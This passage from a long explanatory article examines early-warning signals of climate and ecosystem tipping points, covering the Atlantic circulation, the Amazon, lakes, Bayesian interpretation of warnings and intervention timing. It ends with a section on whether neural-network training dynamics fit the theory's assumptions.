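The stated range, however, covers only the error in estimating the model's constants, assuming that the model itself is right. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen acknowledge that the true uncertainty is larger. To build their index, they subtracted twice the global average temperature, because the far north warms faster than the rest of the world. In one of their own checks, subtracting it only once, as an earlier study had, moves the estimate to 2123 and the range to 2075–2288. They chose the factor of two by matching their index to estimates in which the circulation weakened by 3 million cubic metres per second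 between 1957 and 2004. Lohmann notes that other researchers attribute much of the apparent weakening in ship surveys from those years to the season in which the ships sailed.

The fitted recovery rate is also surprisingly fast. Before 1924, k was about 3 per year, so a disturbance faded in about four months, whereas Clarke and colleagues put the circulation's response time at 15 to 300 years. The monthly temperatures may therefore mainly reflect how quickly the surface water recovers from weather disturbances, and a change in that rate need not mean that the deep circulation is losing stability.

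Ben-Yami, Boers and two colleagues replied in 2024 with *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*. They objected to the assumption that a trend will continue along the fold's curve, to the use of a single index for a whole ocean, and to the way data sets fill gaps in early measurements. When they varied these choices, the estimated date of an Atlantic collapse ranged from 2050 to 8065. The historical record therefore cannot supply a date, even assuming that a fold is approaching, but this does not show that the circulation is safe.

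### Collapses in simulated oceans

Researchers can drive a climate model to collapse and check whether a signal would have given warning. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found rising variance and autocorrelation up to 250 years before a collapse in a coupled ocean-atmosphere model. Detecting these signals required about 550 years of monitoring, and their strength varied with latitude.

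*Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) reports a later, less encouraging test in the Community Earth System Model, a global climate model. The researchers very slowly increased the flow of fresh water added to the North Atlantic over 2,200 simulated years. The AMOC weakened gradually and then collapsed around year 1758. Its flow fell from 10 to 2 million cubic metres per second in about a century, while the flow of added fresh water rose by only 0.03 million.

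They then applied Boers's procedure to the simulated sea-surface temperatures. Variance and autocorrelation did not rise consistently in the 300-year stretches they examined, and over the full run both fell as the collapse approached. The Ditlevsens' method gave a good date from one 150-year stretch in which both indicators happened to rise, but inaccurate dates from most others.

van Westen and colleagues proposed an indicator based on physics instead, the fresh water that the overturning circulation carries across 34°S, the southern edge of the Atlantic. Measurements show that this transport is negative today, which means that the circulation brings salt into the Atlantic. As more fresh water enters in the north, the circulation first compensates by bringing in more salt, so the transport becomes more negative. Eventually the current is too weak to keep up, and the transport reaches a minimum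 and turns back. In the simulation this happened about 25 years before the collapse.

Reconstructions of the real ocean show the transport becoming more negative over the past 40 years, and the team concluded that the circulation is "on route to tipping". The trend is in the direction the model predicts, but the evidence is limited. The indicator comes from one simulated collapse, which required a freshwater input of about 0.6 million cubic metres per second, some 80 times the present melt from Greenland. The team attributes this high threshold to errors in the model's rainfall and expects the real one to be lower. A minimum is also hard to recognise until the transport has started to rise again, and the team had to average over at least 35 years to locate it reliably.

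Researchers proposed more candidate signals in 2026, but it is still unclear which are reliable. van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, simulated the ocean in finer detail. In their simulation, the Gulf Stream jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites have recorded a northward trend since 1993 but no such jump.

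*Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions* (Herrera-Marín, 2026) reanalysed the 2024 simulation. Its method estimates how the vertical structure of the flow depends on its own past and tracks the part that changes most slowly. The method raised an alarm 77 years before the collapse, compared with 29 years for the freshwater indicator. But the same timing rule failed a blind test on the part of the simulation in which the circulation recovered, and the method missed three rapid collapses caused by noise.

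*On the robustness of Early Warning Indicators* (Christiansen and Yang, 2026) examines several climate models with known tipping points in the Atlantic circulation, the subpolar gyre and sea ice. The results depended on choices such as how much to smooth the data, and in some cases the indicators changed significantly only after the tipping point.

### Which quantity to measure, and which collapse to expect

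Lohmann's 2025 model suggests why the strength of the circulation can be a poor indicator of critical slowing down. The model has one box of water for the tropics and two for the north, one for the Labrador and Irminger seas and the other for the Nordic seas. The flow to each northern box depends on how much denser its water is than tropical water.

Near the threshold, the disturbances that fade most slowly are those that make a northern box both warmer and saltier, or both cooler and fresher. Warmth makes water lighter and salt makes it heavier, so the two effects nearly cancel, and the density and the flow hardly change. The variance of the flow therefore stays almost level until just before the collapse, but the variance of a suitably scaled sum of temperature and salinity rises strongly. Boerlijst and colleagues found the same problem in their predator model.

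With two northern boxes, the circulation can also collapse in stages. If the box that receives more fresh water is also the warmer one, the flow to that box stops first and the flow to the other continues until a second threshold. If it is slightly cooler, the effects of temperature and fresh water partly offset each other and both flows stop at once. Measurements from only the box that receives less fresh water then give almost no warning, although its flow collapses too. An observer therefore can't tell from a rise in variance whether to expect a partial or a full collapse.

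The estimated date also depends on which quantity is measured. In this model, extending the trend in k² gave dates that were too early for some quantities and too late for others, and for a few the trend pointed away from the threshold. Lohmann stresses that the model is a minimal illustration and does not indicate how likely a collapse is. The model does show that perfect measurements of the overturning current would not remove the difficulty.

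More detailed models raise further problems. *Anatomy and predictability of tipping points in the high-dimensional climate system* (Lohmann, 2025) reports that the threshold in a global ocean model is fuzzy, because it depends on the starting state and on how fast the ice melts. The model also has many stable circulation patterns, and small shifts between them can change the variance without the overall circulation collapsing.

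### The Amazon

Boulton, Lenton and Boers applied the same reasoning to the Amazon in 2022. They used a satellite measure of the water held in vegetation, which falls when forest dries out or loses leaves and wood. The autocorrelation of this measure had risen since the early 2000s across more than three quarters of the forest, most strongly in drier areas and near human activity. They interpreted this as a widespread loss of resilience.

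The pattern makes physical sense, since drought and clearing should both slow a forest's recovery. But the record may be unreliable because it merges data from several satellite instruments that came into use at different times and became more accurate. Better instruments can raise autocorrelation even if the forest does not change. Suppose the true signal has a variance of 1 and an autocorrelation of 0.5, and each instrument adds independent errors that also have a variance of 1. Data from one instrument then have a total variance of 2 and an autocorrelation of 0.25, while the average of four instruments has a variance of 1.25 and an autocorrelation of 0.40.

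*Spatial correlation increase in single-sensor satellite data reveals loss of Amazon rainforest resilience* (2024) avoids the problem of merging data from different sensors by using one instrument, and also reports a loss of resilience. The result strengthens the case that the forest really is recovering more slowly. It doesn't show that a fold is near, because the climate is changing about as fast as the forest responds.

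### Trends that come from the data

Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, list several ways a climate record can show a trend in autocorrelation or variance without any slowing. Averaging more records together raises autocorrelation and lowers variance, as in the Amazon example. Adding more data points to an interpolated record does the opposite, as may have happened at Lake Erhai.

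Filling gaps with a long-term average is more dangerous, because it can make variance and autocorrelation rise together, which the theory treats as the clearest sign of slowing. One widely used dataset of ocean temperatures and salinities fills gaps this way, and most of its gaps are early in the record. Suppose an anomaly has a true variance of 1 and an autocorrelation of 0.8, and that ships measure it in a random share p of months. All other months read zero. The variance in the record is then p and the autocorrelation is 0.8p. If coverage improves from 40 to 90 percent, variance rises from 0.40 to 0.90 and autocorrelation from 0.32 to 0.72, although the ocean has not changed.

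Ben-Yami, Skiba and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainties in critical slowing down indicators of observation-based fingerprints*, tested for this problem in three ocean data sets. They found that gap-filling can cause false signals, but that signs of critical slowing down in the North Atlantic remained significant after they allowed for uneven coverage. This weakens the simplest objection to Boers's finding.

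Changes in ship coverage do not affect records from natural archives. *Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic* uses the shells of long-lived clams and similar animals. The region appears to have lost stability twice, once in the early 20th century and once recently. The overturning circulation did not collapse after the first episode, so a loss of stability in these waters is not a reliable sign of imminent collapse.

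The recording process can also distort a natural archive. In 2021, Boers and Martin Rypdal used layers of refrozen meltwater in Greenland's ice to argue that the western ice sheet was close to a tipping point. These layers form only in summers warm enough to melt snow, so in a cold period most years have a value of zero. As the climate warms, more years have melt layers and the variation between them becomes visible. Rietkerk and colleagues imitated this by generating random numbers around a rising trend and recording only those above a cut-off. Variance, autocorrelation and Boers's noise-corrected measure all rose significantly.

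Maps of slowing can also show large areas of significant change by chance. If a researcher tests every grid cell on Earth at the 5 percent level, about 5 percent should show a significant rise by chance. But neighbouring places share weather, so chance trends come in large patches and can cover more than 5 percent of the map. Rietkerk and colleagues examined a climate simulation for the years 1120 to 1270, which include the 1257 eruption of the Samalas volcano. Autocorrelation rose significantly over 20 percent of the Earth's surface and variance over 24 percent, though no tipping point was involved. Allowing for the shared weather and the eruption, they calculated that a result would need to cover about 30 percent of the surface to count as significant.

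### Slowing with no tipping point

Even real critical slowing down may lead to a gradual and reversible change. Rietkerk and colleagues ran a simple model of the Atlantic circulation twice, once with a strong salt feedback and once with a weak one. As fresh water increased, the circulation collapsed at a fold under the strong feedback and weakened smoothly under the weak one. All three indicators rose significantly in both runs.

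Sea ice is a second example. In 2015 Till Wagner and Ian Eisenman studied an idealised climate model in which the ice disappears without a bifurcation or sudden acceleration. The autocorrelation of summer ice area still rose as the planet warmed, while its variance fell.

A change in how much heat the surface can store could explain this. Suppose a surface has heat capacity C, loses heat at a rate B for each degree of warming, and receives random heating of strength s. Its temperature then has a recovery rate of B/C and a variance of s²/(2BC). Open water has a larger heat capacity than thin ice. If C doubles, the recovery rate and variance both halve, and the slower recovery raises autocorrelation. The surface is no less stable, because B has not changed. Wagner and Eisenman showed that a similar mechanism can make autocorrelation and variance both rise, so checking that they agree would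 not always prevent a false alarm.

Warning signals in sea-ice models can also make a threshold seem further away than it is. Lohmann uses a model that does have a fold, but in which k² falls slowly at first and steeply near the threshold. Even with exact measurements of k at the start and halfway to the threshold, a straight line through the two values of k² would put the threshold at more than two and a half times its true distance.

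### How much a warning should change the odds

Rietkerk and colleagues warn that studies of climate warning signals are open to the prosecutor's fallacy that Boettiger and Hastings described. To avoid it, they propose using Bayes' rule, which needs three numbers. The prior probability is how likely an approaching tipping point seemed before anyone looked for the signal. The detection rate is the chance of seeing the signal if one is approaching, and the false-alarm rate is the chance of seeing it if none is. Then

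probability after a warning = (prior × detection rate) / (prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)

The table uses invented values and a detection rate of 80 percent.

| Prior probability | After a warning, 5% false alarms | 30% false alarms | 60% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 23% | 13% |
| 33% | 89% | 57% | 40% |
| 50% | 94% | 73% | 57% |

A significance test at the 5 percent level controls false alarms only under its null model, usually a steady random process. Gap-filling, better instruments or smooth changes that also slow recovery could easily push the true false-alarm rate much higher, so the test alone does not justify using the 5 percent column.

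Rietkerk and colleagues worked through an example with their simple Atlantic model. They supposed that an indicator had risen with a Kendall's τ of 0.3, which would be significant in an ordinary test. The probability density at that value was 0.53 in simulations approaching a tipping point and 2.77 in simulations approaching a smooth change. The ratio is 0.191, so the observation was about five times as likely without a tipping point. If an expert had thought a tipping point half as likely as no tipping point, the odds of one would fall from 0.5 to 0.0955, or a probability of about 9 percent. The significant warning should make the expert less worried, because an approaching tipping point would usually have produced a stronger trend. They chose the numbers for illustration, so the 9 percent is not an estimate for the real Atlantic.

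The rule also shows that the strength of combined warnings depends heavily on whether they are independent. With a detection rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 30 percent, one warning multiplies the odds by 2.7, and eight independent warnings multiply them by about 2,500. Boers's eight Atlantic indices would be very strong evidence if they were independent, but many of the measurements behind them come from the same ships and instruments. A fault in the shared data could produce all eight warnings, so together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

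The inputs are hard to choose. Researchers can estimate the detection and false-alarm rates by running a climate model many times with and without a tipping point, but the estimates depend on the model. Researchers also disagree about the prior. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, judged a collapse of the Atlantic circulation this century very unlikely, with medium confidence. But Lohmann describes simulations extended to 2300 or later in which the circulation became very weak and shallow in every model under high emissions and in some models under low emissions. Many researchers also suspect that models make the circulation too stable.

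A prior also needs a time horizon. Du Plessis and colleagues argue that nobody can measure the skill of a prediction that gives no timescale. "The circulation is approaching a tipping point" could be true whether the collapse comes in 2060 or in 2600.

### The case that stability has already fallen

Boers and colleagues interpret the same observations with more confidence in an October 2025 review in *Nature Geoscience*. According to the Planetary Security Initiative's summary of the review, *Destabilization of Earth system tipping elements* (2025), they conclude that the Greenland ice sheet, the Atlantic circulation, the Amazon and the South American monsoon have all lost stability in recent decades and moved towards thresholds that unmitigated warming could cross.

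The argument is somewhat persuasive because positive feedbacks exist in all four systems, warming should weaken the processes that keep them stable, and the indicators moved in the expected direction. The evidence is strongest for the Amazon, where a single instrument gives the same result as the merged record and the losses are greatest where drought and people stress the forest. It is weaker for Greenland because the theory assumes that a system responds much faster than its driver changes, while Clarke and colleagues estimate that the ice sheet responds 20 to 300 times more slowly than the climate is changing.

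Agreement among the four systems is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the systems affect one another. The review warns that slowing in one system can spread to another and create a false signal there, and that interactions can hide a real one. For example, if the Atlantic circulation slowed and altered rainfall over South America, the forest's record could show a warning that originated in the ocean.

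Boers is an author of both this review and the 2024 paper that rejected forecasts of when tipping will occur. The two positions are compatible, since a record can show that a system is losing stability without showing how much stability remains. Rietkerk and colleagues dispute that slower recovery means a tipping point is approaching, but they argue that even a low probability of catastrophic collapse can justify raising an alarm, and that the damage from gradual warming is reason enough to cut emissions.

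## Whether a warning leaves enough time to act

A genuine warning helps only if someone can act on it before the system shifts, which depends on three intervals. The detection delay runs from when slowing starts to when it shows in the statistics. The lead time runs from detection to the transition. The intervention lag runs from the decision to act until the action affects the system.

Suppose m in the fold normal form falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 100 years. The recovery rate, k = 2√m, starts at 2 per year and does not halve until year 75, when m is 0.25. An alarm at that point leaves 25 years before the transition. Trees planted then to restore a lake shore would be too late if they took 30 years to start helping the lake. If m falls twice as fast, the same alarm leaves 12.5 years, and the trees still need 30.

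A measure that takes effect gradually needs less warning than one that has no effect until its last year. Suppose a 30-year programme brings the driver smoothly to a halt. The driver then moves only half as far in those 30 years as it would at full speed, and m stops at 0.10, short of the fold. With the faster driver, m would fall by 0.30, more than the 0.25 left, and the system would collapse.

### How estimation uses up the lead time

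Halving k doubles the variance, so the alarm above should sound when the variance has doubled. But researchers must estimate the variance from a moving window, which also contains older measurements from safer years. The table shows the lead time that remains if researchers know the starting variance exactly and raise the alarm when the average variance in the window reaches twice that value.

| Window length | Lead time, 100-year approach | Lead time, 50-year approach |
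|---|---|---|
| No window, exact values | 25 years | 12.5 years |
| 20 years | 16 years | 4.5 years |
| 50 years | 6 years | none |

A faster driver reduces the warning time in two ways, because it shortens the approach and the window then covers a larger share of it. If researchers also have to estimate the starting variance from the first window, the 6 years in the table shrink to less than 2.

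Sparse sampling requires longer windows. When the recovery rate k is 1 per year, 20 yearly measurements estimate the variance with a typical error of about 36 percent. Monthly sampling over the same 20 years lowers the error only to 32 percent, because consecutive months are so similar. Sampling every five years raises it to about 70 percent, and matching the precision of the yearly data would take a window of about 75 years. The alarm would then come less than two years before the fold.

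### Levers that act quickly and levers that do not

Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009), in *Turning back from the brink*, asked whether the signals come early enough to prevent a shift. They modelled a lake in which large sport fish eat small fish, and the small fish eat the young of the large ones. Either group can dominate. Too much angling can tip the lake towards the small fish. Building houses along the shore can do the same, because it removes the fallen trees in shallow water where young sport fish hide.

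The time available depended on whether angling or shoreline development caused the shift. Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009) reports that cutting the catch could still save the sport fish 10 years into a shift caused by angling, but restoration had to begin at least 45 years before a shift caused by shoreline development. Restoration had to start that early because the trees take too long to grow, Carpenter said in Devitt's *Study: Can nature's leading indicators presage environmental disaster?* (2009).

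The indicators rose strongly only once a shift had begun. A fishing ban could still avert the shift at that point, but regrowing trees would have had to start decades earlier. Biggs and colleagues therefore concluded that the signals often come too late for management, and that slow measures must start well before a shift. Their figures come from one model. A fishing ban would also be a slow measure if it took years to negotiate.

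Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, estimated both how much warning a manager needs and how much the indicators give. They used a model of Lake Mendota that tracks phosphorus in the soil, water and sediment. Phosphorus entered through a factory's pipe in one set of simulations and leached from farmland in another. They let the lake collapse, then went back a chosen number of years and reran the simulation with a management response.

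The fast response began at once and ended the controllable phosphorus input within two years. The slow one began after 10 years and took another 50 to halve the input. Contamin and Ellison also measured how early their two best indicators could detect the coming shift with an acceptable error rate.

| Source of phosphorus | Warning needed, fast response | Warning needed, slow response | Warning the best indicators gave |
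|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 30 years at most | 30 years | up to 40 years |
| Farmland | 35 years | 70 years | up to 5 years |

The indicators gave enough warning to act on phosphorus from the pipe, but not on phosphorus from the farmland. Interventions on farmland take longer to work because phosphorus is already stored in the soil. Farmland runoff also varies with the weather, which hides the warning signal, and this variation grows with the amount of phosphorus in the soil.

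Even the 5 years may be optimistic, because Contamin and Ellison chose the alarm setting that gave each indicator its lowest error, whereas a manager would have to choose the setting in advance. Their best indicator also tracked rapid bursts of phosphorus from the mud rather than critical slowing down, and they caution that indicators may behave less smoothly near a fold.

In a further simulation, a manager let a new factory discharge more and more phosphorus into a lake that already received farm runoff. When the indicator gave a warning, the manager capped the total phosphorus entering the lake. The risk of collapse was low if the warning came more than about 60 years before the shift would have happened. The risk rose steeply with shorter warnings, and collapse was close to certain at about 30 years. But late action still helped somewhat in the earlier simulations, because lakes that collapsed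 recovered sooner if managers had intervened sooner.

### A bloom reversed on a warning

Nobody tried to stop the shift in the 2011 lake experiment. Michael Pace of the University of Virginia later led a team that did try, in an experiment on three lakes. The team gradually added nutrients to one lake, enriched another continuously and left the third alone.

The team compared the first lake with the untouched one every day, using rolling-window statistics and quickest detection, the running-score method described earlier. They had fixed the alarm level in advance and stopped adding nutrients when the score passed it. The algae soon declined, and the lake came to resemble the untouched one. A large bloom formed in the lake the team kept enriching. The University of Virginia (2017) quotes Pace as saying that the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom.

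Because the team set the rule beforehand and applied it to live data, they could not tune the method to a known outcome, as researchers can with historical records. The result is good evidence that a warning can trigger action in time. But the team were adding the nutrients themselves and could stop in a day, while two weeks would be of little use to a manager whose phosphorus comes from farm soil.

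It is also unclear whether the warning prevented a critical transition. The quick recovery shows that the lake had not become stuck in a turbid state. The warning may have come before the lake reached a fold, or the bloom may have been the kind that fades whenever nutrients run out. Stopping the nutrients several weeks later in a similar lake would help distinguish these explanations. Pace said it would be better to cut nutrient inputs from the start.

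### Crossing the threshold briefly

An intervention made after a system crosses the threshold can still work, because the system moves slowly just past a fold. In 2019 Paul Ritchie, Özkan Karabacak and Jan Sieber published an inverse-square law relating how far a driver can exceed the threshold to how long it can stay there without causing the transition.

The fold normal form is dx/dt = m − x², where m is the driver and the threshold is at m = 0. If the driver crosses the threshold and returns along the curve m = −R + ct², it spends a time T = 2√(R/c) beyond the threshold. Here R is the greatest overshoot and c sets how quickly the driver turns round.

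If R equals √c, then x = −√c·t solves the equation. This solution follows the stable equilibrium before the overshoot and the unstable one afterwards, so it marks the border between recovery and collapse. Putting c = R² into the formula for T gives T = 2/√R at the border, and the system recovers if

R × T² < 4

Doubling the time spent beyond the threshold cuts the safe overshoot to a quarter. In the lake model with b = 0.52, the inflow can peak 2 percent above the threshold and stay above it for about 72 time units without tipping the lake, or peak 8 percent above it for about 36. Both periods are much longer than the lake's recovery time, which is 2.6 units at an inflow of 0.03.

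This changes the earlier example, in which a 50-year window gave an alarm about 6 years before the fold. If the measure takes 10 years to act and then reverses the driver as fast as it had advanced, the overshoot reaches 0.0375 and lasts 7.5 years, so R × T² is about 2.1 and the system recovers. If the measure takes 12 years, R × T² is about 7.6 and the system collapses. The driver turns sharply here instead of along a curve, but this moves the limit only from 4 to about 4.2. The same effect probably explains why Biggs and colleagues could save the sport fish after the shift had started.

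The calculation leaves out noise. A system beyond its fold has no barrier to protect it, so one bad storm can leave no time to act. Managers also rarely know where the threshold is, which makes it very risky to plan for an overshoot, even though a system may survive one by luck.

### Fast systems that depend on slow ones

How far a system can safely overshoot its threshold depends on how quickly the system responds, so an overshoot that tips a fast system may not tip a slow one. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, studied what happens to warnings when a slow system drives a faster one.

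They judged a warning by whether it correctly predicted tipping within a fixed period. For each forecast, they extended the trend in k², as Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had done for the Atlantic, but only to the end of the period. If the value at the end of the period was below a chosen level, they predicted tipping.

Even in the idealised case of a single system with a steadily rising driver, the method worked only for short periods and close to the threshold, and its skill fell quickly at longer range. It did substantially worse when the driver could rise and then turn back. In one run the driver stopped just short of the threshold, and the method predicted a collapse that did not happen. Successful management would leave the same kind of record, so if farmers cut their fertiliser in time, a correct warning becomes hard to tell from a false alarm.

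Ashwin and colleagues then linked two systems, with the second responding 20 times faster than the first. If the first system's influence grew in proportion to its state, forecasts for the second kept some skill. If the first system influenced the second only while the first was tipping, forecasts for the second were no better than guessing. A trend for the second system appears only once the first has begun to tip, so any warning lasts about as long as the first takes to tip, however slowly the original driver changed.

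The Greenland ice sheet and the Atlantic circulation may be an example of a warning that comes too late. Meltwater enters the ocean fastest while the ice sheet is collapsing, so the ice sheet would already have crossed its own threshold by the time warning signs appeared in the circulation. Cutting emissions might then no longer stop the melt, so an agency that wanted to protect the circulation would have to act on signs from the ice.

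### Where to set the trigger

A more sensitive trigger gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. Contamin and Ellison's rule raised the alarm when a jump in an indicator exceeded the average of the previous 20 jumps by a chosen number of standard deviations. A lower number gave more lead time. To find the best setting, they counted a warning that came too late as five times as bad as one that came before the danger had begun. They call the factor of five arbitrary, but any choice of trigger implies some weighting of the two errors.

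With these weights, acting is worthwhile when the probability of an approaching transition exceeds about 17 percent, assuming the action will work. If a late warning leaves the action only a 50 percent chance of working, the threshold rises to about 29 percent. Waiting for firmer evidence can therefore make action harder to justify, because the action becomes less likely to work in the meantime.

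The choice of trigger should also depend on the intervention lag. The next table uses the 100-year approach again, with yearly measurements and a 20-year window. The last column gives the chance of at least one false alarm in a century of monitoring a system that stays safe at m = 1. This calculation counts only the five non-overlapping windows, so the true chance is higher.

| Trigger | Typical lead time | False alarm in a century |
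|---|---|---|
| Variance up by half | 35 years | at least 30% |
| Variance doubled | 16 years | at least 3% |

For a measure that takes 10 years, the stricter trigger is better because both triggers leave enough time and the stricter one raises far fewer false alarms. For a measure that takes 30 years, the stricter trigger usually warns too late, so the manager has to accept the false alarms or act without waiting for a signal. No single trigger for a lake suits both measures. A manager could use the sensitive trigger to start slow, cheap measures such as planting trees, and the strict one to impose a fishing ban, which is costly but quick.

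Biggs and colleagues recommend that researchers look for the critical level of an indicator at which managers should act, instead of testing whether the indicator has changed. They propose an indicator based on the ratio of slow to fast fluctuations. A critical level would be easier to write into a rule than a trend, but researchers have to establish it for each system, and few lakes have been through a collapse from which they could estimate it.

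Managers can also shorten the intervention lag. In Contamin and Ellison's slow response, persuading people to act takes the first 10 years, twice as long as the warning their best indicators gave for farmland. Agreeing beforehand who must cut what after a warning would save most of those 10 years.

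## Whether AI training and scaling meet the theory's assumptions

The theory behind early-warning signals assumes a system that stays close to a stable equilibrium while a driver slowly changes, and most training runs do not fit that description. If they did, training would be an excellent place to look for the signals, because developers can pause a run, copy it, disturb the copy and start again, which nobody can do with an ice sheet.

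### How a network is trained

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and estimates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. For a language model, it is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. In each training step, the computer draws a random batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which is how the loss on that batch would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate sets how far the weights move, and training repeats this step thousands or millions of times. Because every batch is a different random sample, the weights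 are randomly disturbed, much as a lake is by the weather.

Suppose one weight is a distance u from the value that minimises the loss. Let c be the curvature of the loss there, meaning how quickly the slope steepens with distance, and let η be the learning rate. In the simplest form of training, one step changes u to

(1 − ηc)u + a random kick

The weight therefore returns to the minimum at a recovery rate k of about ηc per step. The kicks are also proportional to η, so the variance of u is about ηs²/(2c), where s is the strength of the gradient noise. A network that has settled into a minimum recovers from small disturbances as the clear lake does. If something slowly flattened the minimum, c would fall, and variance and autocorrelation would both rise.

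A typical run departs from the theory in several ways.

| Assumption | What the theory needs | What a typical training run has |
|---|---|---|
| State variable | One quantity that represents the system | Millions or billions of weights, summarised by a loss or a test score |
| Slow driver | An outside condition moving gradually towards a threshold | A learning rate that changes on a schedule, with most other settings fixed |
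| Nearness to equilibrium | A system that has almost settled | Weights that are still moving, because the loss is still falling |
| Noise | Small, brief disturbances of constant strength | Random batches, whose effect changes with the learning rate and the weights |
| Separation of time scales | Recovery much faster than the change in the driver | Recovery within a few steps in steep directions, but longer than the whole run in flat ones |
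| What is observed | An even record of the state variable | A loss from a different batch each step, or saved copies of the model many steps apart |

The condition in the last row would be a problem even if a run met all the others. The loss on each batch depends on which examples the batch contains as well as on the weights. If fluctuations in the weights account for 5 percent of the variance in the loss, and the random choice of examples accounts for the rest, the lag-1 autocorrelation of the loss can't exceed 0.05, however slowly the weights recover. Measuring the loss on the same examples each time would remove this problem.

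Early-warning signals also depend on which variable is measured. Many training methods add momentum, so each weight update depends partly on earlier ones. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen calculated that in systems with this kind of inertia, neither the variance nor the autocorrelation of the velocity signals an approaching fold. A researcher who recorded only the weight updates, which correspond to velocity, could miss a slowdown that the weights themselves would show.

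### Training steps are time

The number of training steps measures elapsed time, whereas nutrient inflow to a lake is a driver. A plot of loss against training steps can look like a plot of phosphorus against nutrient inflow, with a long level stretch followed by an abrupt change. But continued training does not by itself move a network closer to a fold, just as time alone does not move a lake with a constant inflow closer to one.

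Most runs are long transients, in which the weights travel from random starting values to wherever they end up. A transient can contain an abrupt change with no driver at all. Let x be how well a network has learned a skill, from 0 to 1, and suppose that

dx/dt = x − x²

If x starts at one millionth, it takes about 11.6 time units to reach 10 percent and only another 4.4 to reach 90 percent. The equation does not change during this time. The equilibrium at x = 0 is unstable from the beginning, and the level stretch looks like a stable state only because x at first grows too slowly to notice. The system is never recovering towards that equilibrium, so there is no recovery rate to fall towards zero.

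This may be how real networks learn some skills. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes theoretical work on simplified networks. In that work, training passes close to a series of such unstable points, making slow progress near each one, and the loss falls rapidly between them. Researchers have not fully established how this relates to the way parts of realistic language models specialise, according to the survey.

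Researchers can test directly whether a training run is near a stable equilibrium by continuing it several times from the same saved copy, with different random batches each time, and comparing the results. If the differences die away, the network recovers from small disturbances. Barez and colleagues report that Frankle and colleagues did this in 2020. Copies made early in training could end up in separate low-loss regions, while copies made later tended to reach solutions joined by a straight path of low loss, so the outcome became stable only partway through training. Even then, the copies did not have to return to the same point, so the test shows that they reached the same low-loss region but does not give a recovery rate.

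Analysing the training loss in moving windows makes the mismatch with the theory worse. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) advises that the mean, variance and autocorrelation of a record should be roughly constant within each window. Detrending can remove a smooth decline in the loss, but not a series of plateaus and sudden drops.

### What could act as a driver

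Developers usually lower the learning rate slowly during training. This cannot make a minimum disappear, because the learning rate sets the size of the steps and does not change the loss itself. But lowering it can still produce a convincing false signal. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks for up to 10,000 steps on a counting task, with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and fell along a cosine curve. If the curve reached zero at the last step, the rate was 15 percent of its starting value at step 7,500 and 2.4 percent at step 9,000.

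Suppose a weight begins with a recovery rate of 0.1 per step and the curvature never changes. With measurements every ten steps, the formula above gives an autocorrelation of 0.35 at the start, 0.86 at step 7,500 and 0.98 at step 9,000. This rise would look like the approach to a fold, although the minimum is as stable as before. The variance would show that it is a false alarm, because it falls to about a seventh of its starting value by step 7,500 instead of rising.

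**Weight decay.** Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which discourages the network from relying on large weights. Unlike the learning rate, it changes where the equilibria are, so it could cause a true fold. Suppose a network multiplies three weights together and the right answer is 1. If all three weights equal x, and λ is the strength of the weight decay, then

dx/dt = x²(1 − x³) − λx

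One equilibrium is x = 0, where the network has learned nothing. The others satisfy x − x⁴ = λ. Because x − x⁴ can't exceed about 0.472, the learned state vanishes when λ exceeds that value.

| Weight decay λ | Network's output x³ in the learned state | Recovery rate k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 0.48 | no learned state | none |

Raising λ slowly would cause critical slowing down and then a collapse of the skill. Lowering λ again would not bring the skill back, because x = 0 is stable at every positive λ. Developers usually keep weight decay constant, as Zhao and colleagues did, so ordinary runs do not vary λ this way.

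Weight decay can also act too slowly for the network to reach equilibrium. The counting networks had a weight decay of 0.1. In the usual method, each step shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay, which was one part in 10,000 at first. At that rate, a weight changed only by decay would fall to 37 percent of its size over the whole 10,000-step run. Because the learning rate fell during training, the weight would still be at about 61 percent when training stopped.

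The proportions of different kinds of text in the training data affect which skills a network keeps, so a slow change in them could in principle carry the network across a threshold. In practice, developers often keep the mix fixed or change it in one jump, for example when they continue training a trained model on a narrower set of examples. The theory assumes a slow driver, so any abrupt shift that followed such a jump would be closer to rate-induced tipping.

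In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. This creates a positive feedback, because a method that earns rewards appears more often and so earns more of them. The rule for giving rewards often stays the same throughout training, and in that case the training steps again measure only the passage of time.

*Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) describes a sign of this process. The model's accuracy on individual maths and reasoning problems rose sharply during training, and the variance in solution length peaked at the same moment. The model was probably using two methods of different lengths, so the variance followed the same p(1 − p) pattern as in a flickering lake. On that pattern, variance reaches half its peak when the new method appears in about 15 percent of answers. This happens slightly before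 accuracy passes 50 percent, but after the change has begun.

The curvature of the loss may be the most promising driver, because it can drift slowly during training and directly determines the recovery rate. Like phosphorus building up in a lake's mud, it is a slow variable inside the system. Researchers usually track sharpness, the largest curvature at the current weights.

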